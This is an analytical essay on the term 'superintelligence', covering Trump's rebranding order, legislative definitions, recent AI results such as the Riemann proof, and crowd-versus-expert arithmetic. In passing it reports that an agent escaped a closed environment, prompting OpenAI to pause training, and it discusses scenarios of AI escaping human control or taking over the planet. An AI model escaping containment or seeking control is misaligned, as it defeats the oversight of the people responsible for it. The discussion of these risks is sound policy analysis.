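Trump announced the new name on September 22, the day he spoke to the United Nations General Assembly (*Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, Walker, 2026). In his speech, he argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes, and he signed the order a week after the speech.

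The technology executives Amodei, Brockman, Huang, Zuckerberg, Elon Musk of xAI and Sundar Pichai of Google also signed a document that day. Stanciuc says their signatures are on the second page of the order, but Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that they signed a separate accord. Compton's version is more likely, since an executive order needs only the president's signature. Either way, the signatures are poor evidence that the six agree on what the word means, because Huang uses it for his staff and Zuckerberg uses it for an assistant that plans recipes.

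The order covers letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents "to the maximum extent permitted by law". The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that agencies don't have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or grants, and that the order doesn't change any statute.

### Trump's reasons

*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order at length. Trump's first reason for the new name is that today's technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when people began to talk about artificial intelligence. His second is that the most advanced systems do much more than imitate or automate parts of human thinking, because they help people do what used to be impossible in science, medicine and nearly every other field. On December 4 he called the new name "a much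 more accurate term", but added that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that people had to be a little careful with it.

The complaint about "artificial" has some merit. The word can mean fake, as in artificial flowers, or made by people, as in artificial light, which is real light. AI researchers meant the second, but people can easily take it to mean fake, which doesn't describe a machine that finds a new proof.

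Replacing "artificial" with "super" doesn't solve this problem, because it swaps a word about where the intelligence came from for one about how good it is. The new name no longer mentions machines, so it could equally describe Einstein's intelligence. "Machine intelligence" would have removed the suggestion that the intelligence is fake without making any claim about ability.

The historical reason is weaker. The computer scientist John McCarthy introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. He and his co-authors wrote about machines that simulate intelligence, which lends some support to the White House's complaint, as Stanciuc reports it, that the old name implies mere copying. But they also wanted machines that could solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves, and they hoped to make significant progress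 in one summer. About seventy years later, today's systems seem to be roughly what they had in mind.

Guy Zidkia, chief executive of mylo AI, defended the new term differently, telling Giella that it acknowledges where the technology is already heading. Trump's order contains a similar claim, that these systems "increasingly represent" a new era. That may well be true, but naming something after what it could become is risky. Patients rely on the distinction between doctors and medical students, so hospitals don't call first-year students doctors, however promising they are.

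### The definition

The order defines Super Intelligence the same way that section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code defines artificial intelligence. Congress enacted that definition in January 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT came out. It covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments".

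The definition depends on the kind of thing a system does and sets no minimum level of ability, so a chatbot that got every question wrong would still count. The statute adds that AI systems perceive an environment, automatically turn what they perceive into a model, and use the model to work out options. This probably excludes an old thermostat, which only switches the heating on below a set temperature. It includes a spam filter trained on past messages, which processes each new email, compares it with a statistical model of junk mail and sorts it accordingly.

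In a January 2025 order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), Trump gave "artificial intelligence" the meaning in section 9401(3). Twenty months later he gave "Super Intelligence" the same meaning, so the two terms cover the same machines.

The main problem is that Trump's reasons are about "today's frontier systems", the most advanced ones, while the definition covers everything from those systems to the software that guesses the next word in a text message. New abilities could justify a new name only for the systems that have them.

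This closely resembles what Stevenson called a persuasive definition. People already associated "superintelligence" with extraordinary power, and the order applies the word to a much larger set of machines, most of them less powerful. The White House has been open about wanting those associations, saying it chose the name because it "more appropriately captures the promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. Trump's phrase "much more accurate" is close to "true", the word Stevenson took as a warning sign.

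The order can fairly be defended as an internal style guide, because a label doesn't have to describe what it names. People accept the word "smartphone" without expecting the phone to be smart, and anyone unsure what a federal document means by "SI" can look it up. This defense is weaker when federal agencies deal with people outside the federal government. The privacy lawyer Jennifer Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that companies may see "SI" in federal materials while state laws, contracts and vendor questionnaires still use "AI".

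A small firm that sells appointment software to a federal clinic might have to state on a form whether its product contains Super Intelligence. If the software predicts which patients will miss their appointments, the correct answer under the order is yes. An owner who knew the term only from the news would probably answer no, and so unintentionally make a false statement to a federal customer.

### The definition still to come

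The borrowed definition may be temporary. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to submit proposed legislation with a federal definition of Super Intelligence, including any changes to the existing definition of AI. The deadline was November 28. A week later there was no public sign of the proposal, though Kratsios could have submitted it without publishing it.

He has two main options. He could propose keeping the present meaning and changing only the name, which would require Congress to amend many statutes but have no other effect. Or he could propose a narrower definition that covers only very capable systems. That would fit Trump's reasons better, but agencies would then need another name for systems such as spam filters, and "artificial intelligence" is the obvious candidate.

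Wiley's lawyers expect the proposal to build on Kratsios's September 23 speech to the UN Security Council. He talked about SI's benefits for growth, science and competitiveness, and argued against new international institutions that might hold it back. These policy positions don't define which machines count as SI.

### Who has adopted the term

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops the government's voluntary AI standards, had updated its AI topic page by the day after Trump signed the order. The page is now titled *Super intelligence*, but its first items still include the "AI Risk Management Framework".

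Giella found the same mixture of terms elsewhere. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, a project to strengthen the AI supply chain, calls it the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times further down. The Department of Energy announced research awards to advance "the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", but half of the twelve projects it listed have "AI" in their names. One is AXIS, short for AI-extended Interfacial Separations, which would have to be renamed under a strict reading of the order.

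Some of this has an innocent explanation. The order leaves older documents such as NIST's framework alone, and scientists may have named their projects before September. The White House has less of an excuse. According to Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026), Trump's own staff were still using the term "artificial intelligence" when he posted on October 8 that anyone who still says it is "THE ENEMY".

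*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) describes a group under the director of national intelligence that includes the vice president and the treasury secretary. Giella reports that the group has since announced guidance on AI compliance. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) notes that some experts call the term "super intelligence" more aspirational than accurate.

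Companies also differ in whether they use the term. According to the French article *Qui utilise la terminologie « superintelligence » ?*, Musk and Zuckerberg have adopted "superintelligence", while the chief executives of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet (Google's parent company) still say "AI". On earnings calls, only Meta and Tesla have moved away from "AI".

Zuckerberg's choice is weak evidence of the order's influence, because he had been promising "personal superintelligence" for over a year. His colleague Alexandr Wang also still uses the word in the older sense. Giella quotes Wang's recent warning that it is hard to imagine people keeping control of superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", a description that would make no sense if the word included spam filters.

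Spelling does not reliably distinguish the two meanings. The industry usually writes one word and Trump writes two with capitals, but the two forms sound the same, and writers already mix them. The summary of Dickey's article uses the single word for Trump's term, and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, uses two words for the older idea.

### California and Congress

Governor Gavin Newsom of California answered Trump within a day. In order N-10-26, dated September 30, he told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". This rejects Trump's policy, but the two orders don't conflict legally because they apply to different officials. Giella nevertheless says that Newsom's order directly contradicts Trump's. Newsom didn't define superintelligence, and by keeping "AI" as the name for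 the whole technology, he left "superintelligence" open to other uses.

In a December 1 post that Giella quotes, Lieu guaranteed that from 2027 Congress would reserve "SI" for the most advanced large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and only for those at or near "the high bar of super intelligence". Lieu clearly has an absolute definition in mind, though he didn't say where the bar is. His definition is also broader than most researchers' because it includes models that are only close to the bar. Read strictly, his wording would exclude a superintelligent machine that wasn't a large language model, but he presumably didn't intend that.

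His guarantee matters mostly because of Kratsios's proposal. Trump can choose the words his agencies use, but only Congress can put a new definition into a statute.

### People who want a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

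The introduction to the call describes companies' goal as superintelligence that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", though the call doesn't define the word. This is an absolute definition, much like Bostrom's, but "all humans" is ambiguous. It could mean each person individually, which is the third rung of the ladder, or everyone working together, which is the fourth. Only the first reading would ban a machine that beat every individual but lost to large organizations.

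In early December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called AI a "national emergency" and urged Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, as Giella reports. The two demands show that he doesn't use the word "superintelligence" as Trump does. If it meant all AI, the ban would make the pause unnecessary.

Some lawmakers have written a definition into a bill. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, under which developers would have to put advanced systems through a federal testing program before releasing them. The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has all of the following features, or that someone could easily modify to have them:

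- It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended settings and toward broad goals.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.
- It could potentially change or improve its own functions in ways that might plausibly escape human control.

The senators' definition sets a lower bar for intelligence than the Statement does. A system need only "match" humans on "most" tasks, while the Statement requires it to "significantly outperform" them on "essentially all". Many systems that researchers would call AGI would meet that bar. But the senators added two conditions that concern danger more than intelligence. Neither Good nor Bostrom required a superintelligence to be autonomous or hard to control.

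### One sentence, three bans

If a law contained the sentence "development of superintelligence is prohibited", what it banned would depend entirely on how it defined superintelligence. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill contains no such ban, so the last column uses only the bill's definition.

| System | Trump's order | Statement on Superintelligence | Hawley-Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
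| Chess program | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Frontier model of late 2026, working as an agent | Banned | Probably allowed | Arguable |
| Future machine that outthinks everyone but only answers questions | Banned | Banned | Depends on how easily someone could make it autonomous |

If a ban on superintelligence used the order's definition, it would outlaw updating a spam filter to catch a new scam or building a program to spot tumors on hospital scans. Nobody has proposed such a ban, and a court would be unlikely to read one that way, since Trump's order defines the term only for its own purposes. Confusion is more likely in speeches and headlines, where an opponent of Sanders could quote the official federal definition and accuse him of wanting to ban email filters.

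The Statement's definition allows the first three systems because each does only one kind of thing, however well. A frontier model is much more general and surpasses most people at many tasks, but it still fails at some that people find easy. "Essentially all" is a demanding standard, so the model is probably allowed for now.

Frontier models are a hard case under the bill's definition. They already work alone for long periods, and a prosecutor could make a good argument that they match people at most cognitive tasks, especially if "human performance" means an average person's rather than an expert's, which the bill doesn't specify. The defense would do better to contest the third feature. An agent escaped from a closed environment in the incident that led OpenAI to pause training, but escaping isn't the same as rewriting one's own functions. The prosecutor could answer that the definition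 requires only that a system could *potentially* do this, and that these models write a lot of the code used to build their successors.

The machine in the last row reverses which definition is stricter. It might be far more intelligent than any frontier model, and the Statement's definition would plainly cover it. The bill's definition might not, because the machine never acts by itself. In practice, though, programmers turn a model that answers questions into an agent by writing software that feeds its answers back to it and carries out its instructions. If that remained easy, the bill's words about modification would extend the ban to this machine.

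Both narrower definitions are hard to apply to a ban on "development". They describe what a finished machine can do, but the ban has to stop people before they finish the machine, when nobody can test it. A company could sincerely but wrongly expect its next model to fall just short of the definition.

Hawley and Blumenthal avoid this in the part of their bill that imposes duties. The testing requirement applies to systems whose training takes more than 10^26 calculations, whether or not they are superintelligent. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same threshold. A regulator can estimate that number before training starts, but it is only a rough guide to ability. If a laboratory learned to get a hundred times as much intelligence from the same computing power, as Zuckerberg fears one might, it could build a machine far more capable than today's and stay under the threshold.

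## Whether the word can be measured, tested on the systems of late 2026

Even existing AI systems are hard to judge against these definitions. By early December 2026, AI had settled several of the most famous open questions in mathematics, but people still disagreed about whether superintelligence had arrived. Some researchers think the field should use different terms.

### The case for dropping it

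*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues in detail against the term "AGI", and much of the argument also applies to "superintelligence". LeCun, a co-author, had said less than a year earlier that everyone would have a staff of superintelligent people.

Goldfeder and colleagues start with the word "general". Human intelligence seems general because people can learn medicine, plumbing or chess, but these are all things that humans happen to be able to learn. Goldfeder and colleagues give the example of Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player ever but isn't good at chess compared with a modern chess program. People call him good because they compare him with other people, and they seldom notice the tasks that every human does badly.

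Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, objected, much as Deutsch does, that a brain can in principle learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues reply, as Deutsch's critics do, that real brains have limited time, memory and attention.

They then require a definition of the field's goal to describe something possible, avoid contradicting itself, and come with a way to measure progress. They test seven definitions and reject them all. In their view, Hassabis's own, a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", contradicts itself because a list of human tasks isn't general. OpenAI's "most economically valuable work" is impossible to measure because the list of tasks keeps growing.

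They rely on the "No Free Lunch" theorem for the first requirement. The theorem is roughly that no method of learning is best for every problem. Suppose a light with two colors has flashed red three times, and you have to guess the next color. If every sequence of colors is equally likely, only half of those that begin with three reds continue with red, so always guessing the same color again works no better than always guessing a change. A learner can do well only by assuming something about the world that turns out to be true.

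The theorem is weaker support than it looks, because it assumes that all problems count equally and so doesn't apply to the Legg-Hutter score, which gives simple problems more weight. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue, correctly, that no finite machine could be strong at infinitely many tasks, but a machine doesn't need a perfect score to have a score.

Bostrom defines superintelligence as superiority in virtually all domains "of interest". This doesn't claim complete generality, so the complaint about self-contradiction doesn't apply to "superintelligence" either. His definition is still open to the complaint about measurement, since he never listed the domains or said whose interest counts.

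Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, raises a deeper problem, that intelligence isn't one quantity. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) likewise calls any single measure a poor proxy for the variety of human abilities. OpenAI's figures for its own AI agents, published in November 2026 as *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, illustrate the problem. In October the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users. If a laboratory's work were nine-tenths monitoring and one-tenth writing that code, the agents would succeed about 74 percent of the time. If the proportions were reversed, they would succeed about 30 percent of the time. The agents would be the same in both cases, and nothing about them determines which figure is their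 real ability.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes capability from power, the ability to change the world. People today have much the same brains as people ten thousand years ago but far more power, because they have better tools and knowledge. A mediocre program that controls a dam has great power, which a highly capable chess program lacks. The word "superintelligence" encourages people to infer power from capability.

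The strongest case for dropping the word "superintelligence" is that people can make any definite claim better without it. "Superintelligence by 2030" could become "by 2030, agents will finish 99 percent of week-long research tasks without help, and companies will let them spend money without asking". The first half is about capability and the second is about power. People could check both, and they could come true in different years.

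### Measuring how fast a system learns

Goldfeder and colleagues propose a replacement term, "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has it if it can learn to exceed humans at anything humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly the system learns new skills, so nobody has to list everything it can already do. They expect specialized systems to outperform general ones, and argue that different AIs should handle tasks as different as protein folding and folding laundry.

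This is close to what Sutskever seems to mean by his superintelligent fifteen-year-old. It is also an improvement in one way, because it distinguishes a system that can learn from one that has memorized the answers.

But "quickly" can mean in little time or from few examples. DeepMind's program AlphaZero taught itself chess in nine hours by playing 44 million games against itself. Someone who played ten games a day for twenty years would play only 73,000. AlphaZero learned in far less time than any human, but it needed about 600 times as many games. This hardly matters in chess, where a program can generate games by playing itself, but it would matter in surgery, where the number of patients is limited.

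The replacement also has some of the faults of the words it would replace. Somebody still has to choose which new tasks to test, and "any task humans can do" is as long a list as the ones Goldfeder and colleagues reject. They don't say what makes a task useful or how fast is fast enough.

### Adults and recessions

Vagueness alone is a poor reason to drop a word. Nobody changes much overnight on their eighteenth birthday, but the law needs a line between children and adults, and eighteen works well enough. "Recession" is vaguer, and people still use it. A common rule defines it as two consecutive quarters of shrinking output, but in the United States a committee of economists decides by looking at jobs, incomes and production together. In 2022, official figures showed US output shrinking for two quarters in a row, and the committee didn't declare a recession. People argued about whether to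 call it one, but they all had the same figures for jobs and output.

"Superintelligence" could work this way too, if people agreed on what to measure. There are candidates. Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann favors what Fletcher and Khan describe as an "Economic Turing Test", which an AI passes if an employer tries it out in a job and hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann would say that "transformative AI" had arrived once AI could pass for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. A team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety scores systems on ten mental abilities, with a well-educated adult as the standard. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, got 57 percent, according to Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*

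The comparison with adulthood is less helpful, because age is a single number that nobody disputes. A threshold for superintelligence would be more like the recession committee's judgment, which works because people mostly trust the committee and nobody pays it to reach a particular answer. Microsoft and OpenAI planned to have a panel decide when AGI had arrived, then stopped making payments depend on the panel's decision. A regulator could still choose a threshold for one purpose, such as deciding which systems need a license. That would make the word usable in that law, but it wouldn't change what Huang or Bostrom meant by it.

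### What AI had done by December 2026

The most famous result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function that governs how often prime numbers occur. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI model Claude and released it on November 20. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent checkers accepted it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) then certified that the proof is correct.

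Hardly anyone expected it so soon. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that expert forecasters had given a 10 percent chance that AI or anyone else would solve another of the Millennium problems, a famous set that includes this one, by the end of the year.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's account, in which he divides the credit between himself and Claude. He wrote that he was combining two ideas in a simplified version of the problem and guided Claude to the right way of extending them. After that, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

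Gary Marcus sees this guidance as a reason to deny that AGI has arrived. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he argues that a true AGI wouldn't have needed a brilliant mathematician to steer it for months. This argument soon became weaker. On December 2, Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem, showing that a well-behaved linear rule for moving the points of a certain infinite-dimensional space doesn't have to keep any smaller flat part of that space within itself. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) attributes the work to an internal Claude model, with Anthropic's researchers confirming it and improving the presentation. Two days later, according to GeekRadar, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing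 spaces that match the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

These results don't weaken Marcus's second argument, which is that Lean can check each step of a mathematician's work, but medicine and business have nothing like it. The Riemann proof shows how much such checking can matter. Goldfeder and colleagues warn that the errors of today's language models multiply as their output gets longer. By that reasoning, a model that got only one line in a million wrong would have about one chance in 24 million of writing 17 million correct lines in a row. Claude's proof is correct anyway, presumably because the checker rejected bad lines and Claude could try again. So the warning applies mainly to work where nothing catches the mistakes.

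Yudkowsky mostly agrees about what the proof shows but finds it much more alarming. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. He compares the proof to a company announcing that it has made a million tons of uranium at 15 percent enrichment, which isn't yet weapons-grade but comes from a process that might get there. Williams considers this possible but also suggests that AI might go on solving the hardest problems in mathematics while struggling to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky and Marcus therefore disagree mainly about how much of the world resembles mathematics, and the most important question is whether AI research does.

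OpenAI's figures suggest that AI research resembles it somewhat. In October the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks it gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. That is fast progress, but a new employee who failed at more than half of such tasks would probably be dismissed.

Forecasting is harder to check, since nobody knows the answer until the event happens. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus, using questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. They had been barely ahead in the spring, but a year before that the gap was 20 points. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained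 people at forecasting events such as elections. The tie is consistent with their view that the future is too unpredictable for anyone to do much better, but it is also consistent with the bots being on their way to overtaking the humans.

AI still makes some ordinary mistakes. When someone asked Claude how likely a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05 percent and called anything above 0.5 percent "badly miscalibrated". The forecaster Peter Wildeford posted the exchange. According to Mowshowitz, Claude then acknowledged that its biggest error was not considering that someone might be asking because the proof already existed. The low number was defensible, since many forecasters expected the proof around 2035, but most people would hear such an oddly specific question and wonder what had happened.

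### What each definition says about these facts

The table counts all of these results as the work of a single system, though no one system is known to have produced them all. This favors AI in the comparison.

| Definition of superintelligence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Huang: smarter than you in its own field | Met | A pocket calculator qualifies |
| The second rung: smarter than any human at one thing | Met | Chess programs have qualified for decades |
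| Trump's order: any AI system | Met | A spam filter qualifies |
| Suleyman in April 2026: models that deliver product value to enterprises | Met | Businesses already pay for them |
| The blogger Noah Smith: roughly human-level reasoning combined with a computer's speed and memory | Met | AI can read a whole scientific literature in minutes and discuss it |
| A mind with ideas no human could learn | Undecidable | Mathematicians have barely begun to study the Riemann proof |
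| Sutskever's fast learner, or superhuman adaptable intelligence | Undecidable | None of these facts measures how fast a system learns |
| Legg-Hutter score | Undecidable | Nobody can calculate it or say where the human level is |
| Morris and colleagues: better than every human at a wide range of tasks | Undecidable | It depends how wide the range must be |
| Zuckerberg: AI that helps you pursue your own goals | Undecidable | It sets no level of ability |
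| OpenAI in November 2026: a matter of degree | Undecidable | OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit is |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Undecidable | It depends what counts as "most" tasks, and whose performance is "human" |
| Good, Bostrom and the Statement on Superintelligence: far better than any human at nearly everything | Not met | Agents fail at most research tasks of a few hours |
| Yudkowsky and Soares: much better than any human at almost all prediction and steering | Not met | Forecasting is prediction, and the bots only tied |
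| Bostrom's speed form: everything a human mind does, much faster | Not met | The agents are fast but can't do everything |
| Bostrom's collective form | Not met | Ten bots together didn't beat ten people |
| Amodei's country of geniuses | Not met | A genius would finish most half-day tasks |
| Google DeepMind: better than tens of thousands of experts | Not met | Ten experts were enough for a tie at forecasting |
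| OpenAI in April 2026: better than the smartest humans with AI to help them | Not met | People who use the agents can presumably finish what the agents can't |
| Expert work in any field, cheaply, for everyone | Not met | Agents succeed at only a quarter of the tasks that involve serving code |

The three mathematical results don't change any of the verdicts. Most definitions in the first group are so easy to meet that much older machines qualify, and only Smith's required anything from the 2020s. The definitions in the last group require success at nearly everything, so success in one field isn't enough, and the evidence that the systems don't meet them comes from much more routine work.

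Oddly, OpenAI's April definition counts the Riemann proof partly as a success for the human side, because Alpöge was a person with AI to help him.

Experiments could settle two of the undecidable cases. Researchers could measure how fast a system learns unfamiliar jobs, and mathematicians could find out whether they can learn the ideas in the Riemann proof. Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof enormously. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that the computer checks show that the code proves the statement but don't explain the proof, and reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years. If mathematicians do learn those ideas, the proof will not be evidence of a mind beyond ours. Most of the other undecidable cases require someone to choose a threshold, which no further discovery about AI will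 determine.

The "not met" verdicts are also uncertain, because they depend on published results and the leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released. The success rate on OpenAI's research tasks doubled in seven months. It can't double many more times, and the remaining tasks may be the hardest, but a few more months of similar progress would remove the main evidence that Amodei's definition hasn't been met. Good's and Bostrom's definitions would take longer to meet, because they require AI to be much better than people, not just as good.

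### People who say it has arrived

When Huang said in March 2026 that AGI had been achieved, he was using a definition that his interviewer, Lex Fridman, had given him. Kahn explains that Fridman asked when AI could start a technology company and build it into one worth $1 billion. Huang said it could do so now, and added, "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." He was describing something an agent might do rather than an actual achievement. Kahn notes that few AI researchers accept this test, because most definitions of AGI cover a far wider range of abilities than a successful business needs. A company can also be worth a billion dollars for a week because investors are excited, which is weak evidence of the founder's ability.

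Others use different tests. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has suggested that some current models have reached a kind of AGI. Fletcher and Khan report that she pointed to one skill, Claude's coding, which she considered comparable to that of the company's best engineers. Elon Musk argued in his lawsuit against OpenAI that GPT-4 was already a form of AGI. He had a legal reason to say so, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI.

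Noah Smith makes the most careful case that superintelligence itself already exists, in his 2026 essay "Superintelligence is already here, today", which Asia Times reprinted. Computers have had superhuman speed and memory for decades, but until recently they couldn't use language or recognize concepts well enough to apply those abilities to most problems. An AI can now read an entire scientific literature in minutes, be an expert in every subject at once and work without sleep, and no human can do any of these things. In Smith's view, AI doesn't need to reason better than a clever person to be superintelligent, because human-level reasoning was the last missing part.

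Smith accepts that AI is jagged, superhuman at some tasks and worse than people at others, but he replies that humans are jagged too. Chimpanzees have better working memory than people, and his rabbit can tell sounds apart better than he can, but nobody concludes that humans aren't intelligent. That is a good answer to anyone who demands superiority at everything, but a less convincing one to Bostrom, who asked only for "virtually all" domains. Failing at half of all short research tasks is a much larger exception than humans' inferiority to some animals in working memory and hearing.

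A commenter on Smith's blog, Noahpinion, objected that people don't usually use "superintelligence" for a system that is well below human level at many common-sense tasks. Another asked why a scientist with a superintelligence would still be working at all, instead of telling it to do the job. The first objection is about how the word is used, while the second is partly about what the systems can do. OpenAI's success rates give the second a fairly direct answer, which is that the scientist is still working because the agent would fail more than half the time.

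Smith also bet that AI could take control of the Earth today if it had permanent autonomy and long-term memory, highly capable robots, and fully automated production of more AI. Apart from memory, these conditions concern power, not intelligence. He would restrict some of them if people don't want to give AI control of the planet. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction makes that policy easy to state, and people can debate it without the word "superintelligence". In a later Noahpinion essay, Smith wrote that AGI or ASI, "or whatever you want to call it", was certainly here, and that the world was still much the same.

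## Whether many ordinary minds can match one better mind

Thousands of AI systems working together might achieve what a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would, even if no single system of late 2026 is one. Huang's picture of a staff and the idea that a swarm of ordinary AIs could outperform whole organizations both depend on something like this. Simple arithmetic shows under what conditions extra minds help. It is harder to say whether real problems meet those conditions, but there is evidence from chess players, volunteers, scientists and AI agents.

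### Three calculations

The easiest way to use many minds is to give them all the same problem and hope that one of them solves it. If each of n attempts independently succeeds with probability p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 percent, 300 attempts have about a 95 percent chance of producing at least one success.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Attempts needed for a 95 percent chance |
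|---|---|
| 50 percent | 5 |
| 10 percent | 29 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.01 percent | 29,956 |
| Zero | No number is enough |

When each person has only a small chance of solving a problem, making everyone ten times more likely to succeed helps about as much as having ten times as many people. But if nobody in the group could ever solve it, adding similar people doesn't help, which is why chimpanzees won't learn to write however many work together.

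Someone also has to recognize the right answer. Suppose 100,000 people each have one chance in 10,000 of solving a problem, and an examiner passes every right answer but also 1 percent of the wrong ones. About ten right answers and about a thousand wrong ones will pass, so an answer that passes is 99 percent likely to be wrong.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic recounts that after a prize of 100,000 gold marks for a proof was announced in 1908, people produced 621 wrong proofs in the first year. The successful proof, in 1995, used techniques that didn't exist in 1908. The entrants' chances were probably close to zero, and more entrants would mostly have produced more wrong proofs for the judges to check.

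Another way to use many minds is to let them vote. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basic result in 1785 for questions with two possible answers. If 101 people each have a 60 percent chance of being right and decide independently, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time, because on average about 61 of them are right, well above the 51 needed for a majority. But if each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 2 percent of the time, and asking one voter at random would work much better.

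The improvement depends on people making different mistakes. Suppose all 101 voters learned the subject from the same textbook, which gives wrong answers to a quarter of the questions, and that they all repeat those answers. On the other questions, each voter is right 80 percent of the time, so each is still right 60 percent of the time overall. But the majority is now right about 75 percent of the time instead of 98 percent, and adding a million more readers of the same book wouldn't raise that. Copies of one AI model all have the same training data, so they are especially likely to share mistakes.

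A third calculation concerns speed. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued in 1967 that the part of a job that must be done in sequence limits how much extra processors can speed it up. If a fraction s of the work is sequential, n workers speed up the whole job by a factor of 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n), which never exceeds 1/s.

Suppose a project takes one person 100 days, and ten of those days go to steps that each depend on the one before. Ten people could finish in 19 days and a hundred in just under 11, but even a million would need more than ten. If a tenth of the work is sequential, adding people can't make it more than ten times faster. A mind that thinks twice as fast would finish the sequential steps in five days, which adding people can't do.

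### Crowds against chess champions

In June 1999 Garry Kasparov, the strongest chess player in the world, began an online game against anyone who wanted to vote on the replies. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Each side made one move every two days, and the crowd played whichever move got the most votes, even without a majority. Microsoft, which ran the match, recruited four young players to recommend moves, because a similar crowd had lost easily to Anatoly Karpov in 1996. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

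The crowd did well partly because it organized itself around one of the advisers. Irina Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion, kept a tree of the moves and replies that people suggested on the forum, so they didn't have to repeat each other's analysis. She found a tenth move that nobody had played in a recorded game, and the crowd voted for it. It then followed her advice on every move up to the fiftieth. Some much stronger players began sending her their ideas.

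The crowd also lost by following Krush. Computer analysis later proved that the position after move 50 was a draw with perfect play, but on move 54 the crowd chose her recommendation, which was the losing mistake. Étienne Bacrot, the highest-rated of the four advisers, had recommended a move that would have saved the game, and the crowd didn't recognize that he was right.

Magnus Carlsen played a bigger crowd in April and May 2025, in a form of chess that shuffles the pieces on the back row. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that the crowd, advised by five coaches, cast 508,000 votes over six weeks and forced a draw on move 32. The organizers had not expected this result, according to The Independent's *Epic 46-day chess match that pitted Magnus Carlsen against 143,000 people*.

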